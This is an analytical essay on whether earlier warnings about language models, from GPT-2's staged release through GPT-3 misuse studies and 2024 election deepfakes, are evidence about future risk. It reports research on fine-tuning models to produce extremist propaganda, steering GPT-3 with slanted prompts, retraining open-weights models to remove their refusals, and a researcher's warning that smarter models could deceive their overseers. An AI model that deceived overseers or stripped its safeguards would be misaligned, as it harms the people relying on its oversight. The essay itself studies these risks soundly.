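# Do past warnings about language models tell us whether the next one is dangerous? The record from GPT-2 onward and its use in regulation

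## The argument from past warnings and its terms

Since 2019, the companies that build large language models and outside researchers have repeatedly warned that a new model or its successor could do serious harm. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then published it that November. Later models came with warnings about propaganda, biological weapons, computer intrusion and human extinction. None of the models has caused a catastrophe so far. Critics of AI regulation, and some critics of the AI companies, conclude that such warnings no longer deserve much attention. Defenders answer that many of the warnings were conditional or concerned models that did not exist yet. The dispute matters to lawmakers because they have to decide how far to restrict systems before anyone has built them.

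### Language models, generations and access

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random. Training gradually adjusts them until the predictions come closer to real text. Nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand. *GPT-2* (Shibuya, 2022) explains that whatever the model has learned is in the parameters, and that OpenAI's first GPT model could already attempt some tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

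That result gave OpenAI a reason to build a larger version of the same model. GPT-2 kept the design of GPT-1 but had 1.5 billion parameters, ten times as many, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Adding parameters or training text increases the computation needed. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of text, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 8 × 10^23 operations. Proposed rules often use this total, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a proxy for how capable a model is.

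Computing power improves a language model's abilities by reducing its prediction error. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in computing power consistently cut this error by about a tenth. Predicting text well takes more than grammar, since a model needs some chemistry to continue a chemistry exam well and some programming to continue a half-written program. But this trend describes average error, and nobody has a comparably reliable formula for which skill will appear at which size. First impressions don't help much either. Gwern, in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, recalls that most people were disappointed with GPT-3 in May 2020 because its benchmark scores had risen only moderately for so much added size. Half a year later, its output had been impressing people for months.

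A "generation" is a loose unit. It means a successor model that the developer gives a new name, usually one with far more computing power or better training behind it. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-1, and GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it launched the model in 2023.

Companies also provide access to their models in different ways. A company can keep the parameters on its own computers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). It can then watch for abuse, refuse requests, ban a customer or switch the model off. If the company instead publishes the parameters, the model is called an open-weights model. Anyone can then download it, run it in private and retrain it, for instance to remove its refusals, and the company cannot recall the copies. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an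 API, while Meta released its LLaMA models openly, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

### The argument as its users make it

In its standard form the argument has four steps:

1. Developers or outside researchers warned that GPT-2 could do serious harm, and later gave similar warnings about GPT-3 and GPT-4.
2. OpenAI released each of these models anyway.
3. No catastrophe followed.
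4. So the next warning of this kind deserves little weight.

At a summit in December 2024, the technology columnist Kevin Roose told a group of experts that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world" (The New York Times, *The A.I. Revolution*, 2024). Roose was describing how audiences react, which is a weaker claim than saying the audiences are right.

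The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He criticised Anthropic, which had withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at finding security flaws, then sold a version with safeguards two months later. He pointed out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, now run Anthropic, and summed up seven years of their conduct as "scare, hype, release". In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport thought the Mythos announcement sounded like a repeat of a 2024 warning about GPT-4. Researchers had reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of the known security flaws they gave it, while GPT-3.5 could exploit almost none, and they questioned the wide deployment of such systems.

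Marcus's version combines two arguments. The first is that past warnings were wrong, so the next one probably will be too. The second is that a company gains publicity and investment by calling its product dangerous, so its warnings carry little information, even if past warnings were accurate. The second argument doesn't apply to warnings from anyone who gains nothing by making them.

The fourth step does not by itself lead to any view about rules, either. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, dismisses the industry's alarms ("None of that has come to pass"), but does so in a piece for Pull the Plug, a British campaign against AI. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, disagrees with opponents of regulation and argues that if outsiders cannot tell a justified alarm from an advertisement, governments need the power to check.

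The second step is weaker than it appears because the models' records cover different things. GPT-2's parameters have been on the open internet since late 2019, so its record is that of a model without safeguards. GPT-3 and GPT-4 stayed on company servers, behind filters and terms of use, so their record reflects those safeguards as well as the models. The same is true of Mythos, since the public got Fable, a version with guardrails, as Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* makes clear. This difference narrows with time. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) noted that by 2024 it cost about $20 to train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch, and much larger models were free to download.

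A broader version of the argument covers all technology. On Roose's panel, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo remarked that people had once seen trains and electricity as the end of the world too. The historical record gives this little support. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers of the 1880s feared overhead wires, which did kill people, but these were fears of local harm. When a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider from creating a black hole, many physicists explained why it would not, whereas many AI experts are themselves worried about AI. Marcel2 asked several people in AI safety for a dataset of past predictions of doom from new technology, and none of them knew of one (*Marcel2's quick takes*). Without such a dataset, a claim that these predictions usually fail rests on whichever examples come to mind.

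### The search for failed predictions

If many past warnings have failed, it should be possible to list them. In December 2024, a writer who openly sides with the safety advocates asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. The writer reported in early 2025 that no reply met that description.

Many of the replies, and much of what critics cite in print, were proposals for rules. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed audits and security duties for models above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that models in public use had already passed. The writer thought the threshold was a mistake that adds to the impression of false alarm, but a proposal to regulate at some level is not a prediction of disaster at that level. Three other documents that critics cite are not failed predictions either: the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause,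 the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many AI scientists signed that year, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. None of them gave a date or called the models of the day an immediate danger. The closest example to a failed prediction was a claim attributed to StopAI, a protest group. According to one reply, the group had once claimed that any model above 10^23 FLOP risked causing extinction, and had later deleted the claim from its website. The writer found this plausible but could not verify it, and asked readers not to judge a movement by its fringe.

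The exercise is weak evidence. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, and the writer admits that the followers who saw it leaned heavily to one side. The person who set the criteria also had a stake in the result, and made them strict. "Specific" and "catastrophe" together exclude most of what developers warned about in 2019, which was fake news and other small-scale abuse. The search is therefore relevant to the charge that safety advocates keep predicting the apocalypse, but almost irrelevant to the more modest charge that they overestimated risks such as disinformation or help for amateur weapon-makers.

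The defenders also face a difficulty, because people who make no dated predictions cannot have any confirmed or falsified. Their lack of failed predictions is compatible with excellent foresight and with none at all. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the related complaint that the book's case for disaster relies on invented stories and offers almost no experimental evidence from existing systems. The writer did offer one test, which is that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years.

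### Three kinds of claim

Part of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of claim as the same. A present-danger claim is that releasing a particular model, as it stands, will cause serious harm. *How scary is Claude Mythos* makes a clear claim of this kind, that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". That claim applies only if such groups have the model, and Anthropic's sale of a version with safeguards did not meet this condition. A fair test would require criminals to have Mythos, or an equally capable model, without the safeguards.

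A developer makes a cannot-rule-out claim when its tests do not exclude a dangerous ability and it takes precautions for that reason. Clark came close to making one in March 2023, in a remark recorded in Willison's *4 items tagged “jackclark”*. He said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, and so nobody knew the full range of plausible misuses. The remark lacked only a safeguard adopted for that reason. After such a claim, the model should usually turn out not to have the ability. If evaluators see a 10 per cent chance that each of ten models has some dangerous ability, and nine turn out not to have it, the evaluators were right about all ten, even though critics will be able to cite nine "failures".

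A next-generation claim is about the successor to today's models, so a harmless model on the market today does not contradict it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made such a claim in an essay on AI policy, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". These claims can be tested once the successor is released. For example, a claim made in 2020 that the model after GPT-3 would be dangerous could be checked against GPT-4. A forecaster who moves the predicted danger to the next model at every release builds up a record of failed predictions. Amodei's "soon" makes it hard to say when his own claim should be judged.

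Real warnings often combine present-danger and next-generation claims. In late 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. That is a present-danger claim about models that outsiders cannot examine. One researcher also made a next-generation claim, that if companies keep making models smarter, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Both claims appear in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, and readers who remember only the headline will treat them as one claim when they judge whether the warning was right.

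### Scoring a warning

A warning is borne out on time if what it describes happens within the stated period and at the stated scale. It is borne out late if this happens at that scale but after the period has ended. Clark, looking back on GPT-2 in 2024, thought late arrival was typical. In the passage Willison quotes, he wrote that risks forecast from a good understanding of the technology do arrive, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. A warning borne out late still counts as a false alarm for its original date. It deserves its own entry because the forecaster had the mechanism right, and because adopting a rule too early has different drawbacks from adopting one against something that never happens.

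A warning is not borne out if the period it covers has ended, nothing like what it predicted has happened, and no precaution can explain why. For some warnings, that period has not ended. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call the prediction a failure before 2043.

The last outcome, untestable because precautions were taken, is the one most open to abuse. The standard example is the year-2000 computer bug. Programmers spent more than a decade repairing software that stored years as two digits, the date passed quietly, and much of the public decided that the alarm had been silly. But almost anyone whose forecast failed can say that precautions prevented the harm. That explanation should count only where the precaution could have prevented the harm, and only for as long as nobody else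 could easily do the same thing without the precaution. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 does poorly by this standard. The engineer Chip Huyen said at the time, as The Decoder reports, that others could very easily replicate the work, and alternatives were already available when the full model came out.

Before any of these labels can go on, the warning has to come apart into three questions: whether the model had the ability, whether anyone used it for harm (or the system did harm unprompted), and whether the harm became large. Different evidence answers each of them. Capability evaluations bear on the first, police and company incident reports on the second, counts of victims and losses on the third. The probability of large-scale harm is the product of the steps:

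P(large harm) = P(ability) × P(misuse, given ability) × P(large scale, given misuse)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9 for the ability, 0.5 for misuse and 0.02 for the scale of harm. Their product is 0.009, or just under one in a hundred. A forecaster who was right about the ability but badly wrong about the scale will seem right to someone who checks the first step and wrong to someone who checks the third. Commentators often check different steps. Marcus is judging the third when he writes that the world has not ended. The Decoder is judging the first when it contrasts GPT-2 with Mythos, noting that with Mythos, Anthropic could point to thousands of real security flaws.

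## GPT-2: what OpenAI feared in 2019 and what happened

OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which also explained why the lab was withholding most of the work. The post described four possible malicious uses of such models: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI added that there might be other uses it could not yet anticipate. It gave no dates, probabilities or estimates of scale.

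The evidence behind the list was thin. OpenAI published hand-picked samples of GPT-2's writing and explained that a good one usually took a few tries. On topics that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit, about half of the attempts were reasonable. The model did worse on technical topics, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. The closest thing in the post to a test of misuse was a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained further on Amazon reviews until it could write a review with a chosen star rating.

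OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2, the code for generating text with it and a technical paper. It withheld the full model's parameters, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

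### The phrase "too dangerous to release"

These words come from the press and do not appear in OpenAI's post. The next day, The Independent published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), although the article's second sentence mentioned only a worry about misuse. Zeus News noted a similar headline in Wired and one in The Guardian about bracing for the robot apocalypse. By November, journalists were attributing the phrase directly to OpenAI, as in The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share*.

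OpenAI was partly responsible for the headline it got, because it withheld the model and warned reporters about misuse. It briefed selected journalists under embargo, which The Next Web called normal practice. It also let a few of them use the full model but refused academics access, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized. David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, told Wired that someone with malicious intent could use the system to make "high-quality fake news", according to The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*.

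Still, the wording determines what kind of claim GPT-2 counts as. OpenAI's statement is closer to a cannot-rule-out claim, because OpenAI could imagine the misuses, had not measured them and took a precaution in the meantime. The fit isn't perfect, since it had run hardly any tests that could have ruled out the danger. "Too dangerous to release" would be a present-danger claim, which a harmless release would make a false alarm. OpenAI also made a next-generation claim in the post. It expected its safety concerns about publishing to grow over time, and it wrote about large language models in general becoming easier to steer.

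### Four releases in nine months

The February post contained no schedule, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI announced the staged release in May. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, later gave the full sequence. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, had come out with the announcement. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. (OpenAI's early posts put the three smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million.)

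OpenAI wanted to learn from each model before publishing a larger one. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk than the smallest model but much less than the full one, and that many others could already train something similar. It gave outside partners, including researchers at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, access to the larger models under contract. It also published a large collection of text generated by all four models so that anyone could try to build a tool to detect such text.

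The plan made sense only as long as nobody else published a full-sized model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a copy with 1.5 billion parameters and announced that he would release it in defiance of OpenAI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Leahy reported in his *Addendum* that his copy performed significantly worse than GPT-2, although it matched the original in most technical details. Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a similar model that August, partly to show that they could.

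Other groups followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, their fake-news generator, and the start-up Hugging Face kept some of its models private. So groups that replicated a model didn't always publish it, and OpenAI seems to have persuaded others to hold back at least once.

In November, however, OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August. It went ahead with the last stage anyway, so that the field would have a complete staged release to study. The delay had kept models of this size from the public for roughly six months, but its last three months protected very little. Later developers could not count on a delay even that long. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the parameters, but *The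 Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the parameters leaked 12 days later.

### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. They gave each of the three larger models the first paragraph or two of a real New York Times article, had it produce 20 continuations, and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66 per cent of the time. They found the two largest models' articles credible around 75 per cent of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for genuine Times articles. In the figures OpenAI published in August, one group of readers judged 72 per cent of the synthetic articles credible, against 83 per cent of the real ones.

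Choosing the best outputs by hand makes a model look better than it is, and somebody running a large spam operation would not have time to do it. Kreps and McCain therefore repeated the work with an automated pipeline, in which a script discarded texts with obvious faults and nobody picked the best of the rest. They also combined separate ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into a credibility score. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The first rough doubling in size added 0.65 points, and the second added only 0.19. The full model's advantage was greater in its best texts than in its average ones. Many readers noticed mistakes but excused them because the story seemed plausible.

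OpenAI cited the small rise in credibility scores from the 774-million-parameter model to the full model as a reason to publish the full model. This is a fair argument that publishing it added little risk, since the 774-million model was already public, but it is no evidence that the 774-million model was harmless. If anything, the scores support the original worry, because readers found text from all three models fairly credible.

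Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at Middlebury asked whether extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They assembled four sets of texts: manifestos by white-supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each set, continuing its training on those texts alone, and generated about 50 passages from each copy using the same opening words. They had no good way to measure ideology directly, so they counted distinctive words and used an algorithm to sort the passages by topic. The passages separated clearly by ideology and used the vocabulary of their sources.

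The imitation was sometimes inconsistent. One passage from the white-supremacist copy of GPT-2 called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its usual theme, apparently because one of the manifestos repeats its opponents' arguments in order to answer them. More importantly, the Middlebury team had planned a survey of human readers but not yet run it. They had shown that a group with modest skills could produce text in its own style, but had no evidence that the text would recruit or radicalise anyone.

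GPT-2's text was hard to detect reliably. A simple classifier, tested on an even mix of real and generated text, was 88 per cent accurate on the smallest model's text and 74 per cent on the full model's, where guessing would give 50. A stronger detector reached about 95 per cent on the full model. OpenAI thought this was too low for the detector to be used alone, and in August it had said a platform would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy.

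An example shows why. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 posts are machine-written and that the detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so more than four in five of its flags are wrong. At 99.9 per cent, it would catch nearly all the machine-written posts and wrongly flag about ten others. Detection was also harder when texts were short, as most social media posts are, or when the model had been fine-tuned. GROVER's detector missed most of the text from Middlebury's fine-tuned models, but it hardly ever flagged human writing, so even a few flags from one account would be a reason for suspicion.

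OpenAI also looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people talking about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and no attacks. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Most of the people involved understood little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had drawn their attention. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

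This finding is weak evidence of what an immediate full release would have done, because outsiders could download only the smaller models during those nine months. Forum monitoring also works best for detecting amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues warned that they could not see what states and skilled criminal groups were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They did conclude that the threat from less skilled users was not as immediate as they had thought. OpenAI had therefore corrected its estimate of the timing within the year, before most of the critics who now cite GPT-2 had written about it.

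### The dispute in 2019

Machine-learning researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics generally thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to get attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt. According to CSET, policy specialists were largely positive, even when they doubted that this particular model was very risky.

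Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model would hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources, while anyone with bad intentions could rebuild it from published work, including OpenAI's own paper. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, which supports her second point. But replication took money and skill, and the people OpenAI had seen discussing misuse had little of either.

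The EFF criticized how OpenAI held the model back, without claiming that holding it back was wrong. It complained that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of risks instead of a risk assessment, and had given no access to researchers who might have checked the list. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the manufacturer has repaired it, because nobody could repair society's exposure to fake text by a given date and the risk would only grow as powerful institutions built their own models. OpenAI later gave partners access, published its findings and completed the release, so within nine months some of this criticism had been addressed or no longer applied.

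In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but knowing about Photoshop makes people doubt a strange photograph. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because the public didn't know that photographs could be altered. On this view, publishing a text generator widely is itself a defence. Zhang also thought that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse, and pointed to a story about a unicorn that has one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He softened this criticism after learning that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the selected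 ones.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied, also in The Gradient, with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He was mostly worried about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. Somebody had recently flooded an American consultation on internet rules with fake supportive comments, which were easy to spot because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could write as many differently worded comments as anybody wanted. But Zelikman wrote that GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet", and he thought somebody would put a copy online within months whatever OpenAI did. He still supported withholding it because he thought the field needed to practise such decisions on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

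Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI gave a similarly limited defence, saying they were not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm. Some of the strongest language came from outside OpenAI. Zelikman quotes Howard telling The Verge that the technology existed to fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech". People who remember a prediction that GPT-2 would ruin the internet may be thinking of his comment.

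### Clark's verdict after five years

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* (2024) that every use on the list had come about, but mostly through much better systems that arrived far later. He said that what the team had seen as "imminent and significant" was further away than they thought and, so far, less significant. This admission makes OpenAI's judgment look worse than the text of its GPT-2 post does. If the team believed that the harm was imminent, their private forecast was close to a claim of present danger, and it was wrong.

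Clark also thought the list had left out what was probably the most disruptive use of language models, which was producing low-grade text to make money online. The people doing this did not need to be malicious. OpenAI had asked what an evil version of itself would do with the model, but few organisations have that kind of skill. Misuse spread when tools became simple enough for ordinary people to use, as with browser-based image generators and later ChatGPT.

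His account of the misuses comes from a participant's memory and general knowledge, and he gives no counts or cases. He faults the original post for the same lack of evidence. OpenAI had studied synthetic news articles, but it had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation, and outsiders could not judge whether that worry was sound.

Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies of it, a more uncomfortable possibility for defenders of staged release. In his account, researchers saw OpenAI break with the custom of open publication and set out to prove it wrong, which led to GROVER, Salesforce's model CTRL and the Brown students' replica. The replica fits this explanation well, but GROVER fits it poorly, since its team adopted a staged release of its own and discussed possible threats with OpenAI. Nvidia had meanwhile trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, which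 suggests that larger models were coming in any case. Any estimate of the effect's size is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019.

Falling training costs would have defeated a longer delay. Clark took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train, doubled it to be cautious, and compared it with roughly $250 to $500 in 2024. A drop from $100,000 to $500 is 200-fold in five years, so the cost halved about every eight months. He concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper at this rate, and he has since become wary of giving regulators powers that are hard to take back. However, his argument concerns a fixed level of ability. The newest models can still be too expensive for almost everyone to train for a while, and the value of a six-month delay depends on what defenders can do in that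 time. In 2019 they produced a detector that was not accurate enough to use on its own.

The table below treats each use that OpenAI said it could imagine as a prediction, although OpenAI's wording was weaker than that. For the years after 2019, the table relies on Clark's account. "Late" means only that this kind of event happened later, regardless of scale, because OpenAI never stated one.

| What OpenAI expected in February 2019 | What happened with GPT-2 in 2019 | Score |
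|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Readers found samples credible; OpenAI found no campaign | Late, and milder than feared |
| Impersonation online | OpenAI reported no test and no case | Late, and milder than feared |
| Abusive or faked social media posts | Middlebury produced extremist text; OpenAI found no real use | Late, and milder than feared |
| Spam and phishing | Some discussion on forums, no working code | Late, and milder than feared |
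| Writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation, speech recognition | Developers built writing and coding assistants within months | On time for writing, later for the rest |
| Replication by other researchers | More than five groups by August | On time |
| *Not on the list:* low-grade text made for money | No warning | Miss |

Developers found good uses for GPT-2 sooner than bad ones. Within months, the company behind Grammarly had published work on correcting grammar with it, and a former OpenAI intern had built a tool that completed programmers' code. The gap may be partly an illusion, because people advertise useful products and hide abuse, but it fits Clark's explanation that misuse required better models and easier tools.

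### Timing and kind of harm

The harms OpenAI had thought were close were years away, and a government that had passed an emergency law against GPT-2 in February 2019 would have been restricting the wrong model. OpenAI made this mistake by looking mainly at what the model could write. A capability evaluation such as Cornell's would have increased the alarm, since readers did find the articles credible, but hardly anyone was in a position to use them. Solaiman and colleagues recognized this by November 2019. They expected that somebody would eventually build a simple public tool for producing text at scale, thought this would let unskilled people misuse the technology, and wrote that it was hard to predict when. This was a better forecast than the one OpenAI had made nine months earlier, and the lab had more evidence by then.

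OpenAI was much better at predicting the kinds of harm, but it deserves only moderate credit for this. Propagandists, impersonators and spammers were already at work in 2019, and it took little foresight to expect them to adopt language models. OpenAI did not predict the flood of dull commercial text, which was harder to foresee.

GPT-2 also counts less against later warnings when they concern a different kind of harm. Zhang, one of the lab's clearest critics, wanted the model published because he thought the public could learn to distrust fake text. In the same essay, he wrote that nobody should make sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies easily accessible, such as lab-engineered viruses. His reasons for releasing GPT-2 are therefore not grounds for dismissing a warning about a model that could help someone make such a virus.

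## Propaganda, spam and persuasion: warnings from GPT-3 onward

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, it repeated most of its warnings about the misuse of GPT-2 but was more careful about timing. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) listed misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent student essays, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and pretexting (inventing a story to get information out of someone). They reasoned that many of these activities are limited by a shortage of people who can write well, which a good text generator would ease.

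Brown and colleagues didn't expect GPT-3 itself to do much damage. On the forums OpenAI monitored, experiments with language models had become rarer since GPT-2 and none had led to a successful operation, so they judged that the threat from users with low or moderate skill was "not immediate". Threat analysts told them that state-backed groups had not visibly changed their operations either. One obstacle was reliability, because if a bot produces nonsense even 1 per cent of the time, somebody still has to check its posts before they go out. They expected researchers to build more reliable models eventually, and malicious groups to take more interest when that happened, but they didn't say when.

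### Tests of GPT-3

Brown and colleagues measured whether readers could recognise GPT-3's writing. They took 25 headlines from a news website, had models of different sizes write articles of about 200 words for them, and mixed these with the real articles. For each model, about 80 Americans judged who or what had written each piece. Their judgements were right 52 per cent of the time for GPT-3, when guessing would give 50, compared with 76 per cent for the smallest ordinary model and 86 per cent for one that the team had made bad on purpose. With articles of about 500 words, the figure for GPT-3 was again 52 per cent. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) found that untrained evaluators could not tell GPT-3's text from human text in three domains. Training may not help much, since the three kinds tested in that study brought no significant improvement in accuracy across all three domains.

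Text can pass as human without persuading anyone. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published by Ben Buchanan and colleagues in May 2021, went further and tested GPT-3 on six tasks involved in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate-change denial. In a small trial, it was reasonably good at rewriting news articles to fit a different worldview. It easily imitated the style of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ruling cabal, though the team could not tell how QAnon's followers would respond. In the persuasion task, the share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people.

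Humans and a machine produced that result together, so Buchanan and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 would let human operators produce far more messages of moderate to high quality. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), they also wrote that no existing system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that had run a disinformation campaign during the 2016 American election. They called a flood of automated deception plausible but not inevitable.

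A later experiment supports their view of GPT-3's ability to write propaganda. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3's propaganda persuaded readers nearly as well as real propaganda from Iran or Russia. The text was no better than what people were already writing, so GPT-3 would help a propagandist by making text cheaper to produce.

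McGuffie and Newhouse, two of the Middlebury researchers who had tested GPT-2 for extremist use, repeated the exercise on GPT-3 in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020). They reported that their GPT-2 experiment had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training, and that the resulting model could write only in the style of a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt. Without examples, it gave neutral and mostly correct answers to questions about QAnon. After three slanted questions and answers, it replied to the same questions as a believer would. McGuffie and Newhouse took every published sample from their first or second attempt, so the samples were not rare successes. But they again did not test the output on human readers, and they left a survey of believability to future work.

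They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong, but warned that extremists would probably succeed in using a similar model that had none. They also thought distrust might limit the danger, because people who distrust everyone outside their movement might come to distrust anonymous text as well.

### What OpenAI found its customers doing

Because GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers, the company could watch for abuse. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which covers roughly the first two years, reports that OpenAI had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. These abuses included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, both of which had been less prominent in OpenAI's forecasts than influence operations. The company's rules and monitoring had at first focused on misleading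 political content and, for its code-writing model Codex, on malware.

OpenAI also capped the length of GPT-3's output, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps made little difference to how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts could be the greater risk, because they can amplify existing misleading content.

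OpenAI had included spam on its lists in both 2019 and 2020, so it predicted that kind of abuse but misjudged how common it would be relative to propaganda. It published no counts by type, so outsiders cannot tell how far off it was. The review also covers only the abuse OpenAI caught, and a careful propagandist would have tried to avoid notice.

This kind of policing is a weaker explanation for any lack of harm from 2023 onward, because people could then run Meta's LLaMA models, which were far more powerful than GPT-2, without a company monitoring their use.

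### The elections of 2024

More than two billion people voted in 2024, and many commentators expected AI fakes to mislead them. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result that year. It had counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*. The institute said the effect was small mainly because AI content was scarce compared with false statements from politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed it often agreed with it already.

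Some people did try. Digital Watch's *AI threats to democracy spark concern in new report* notes that the institute's researchers also saw AI-driven bot farms imitating real voters.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined every case in a database that WIRED magazine had compiled from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a synthetic copy of it to speak to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar with actors, impersonators or ordinary editing software would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, in which fakes made without AI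 outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one.

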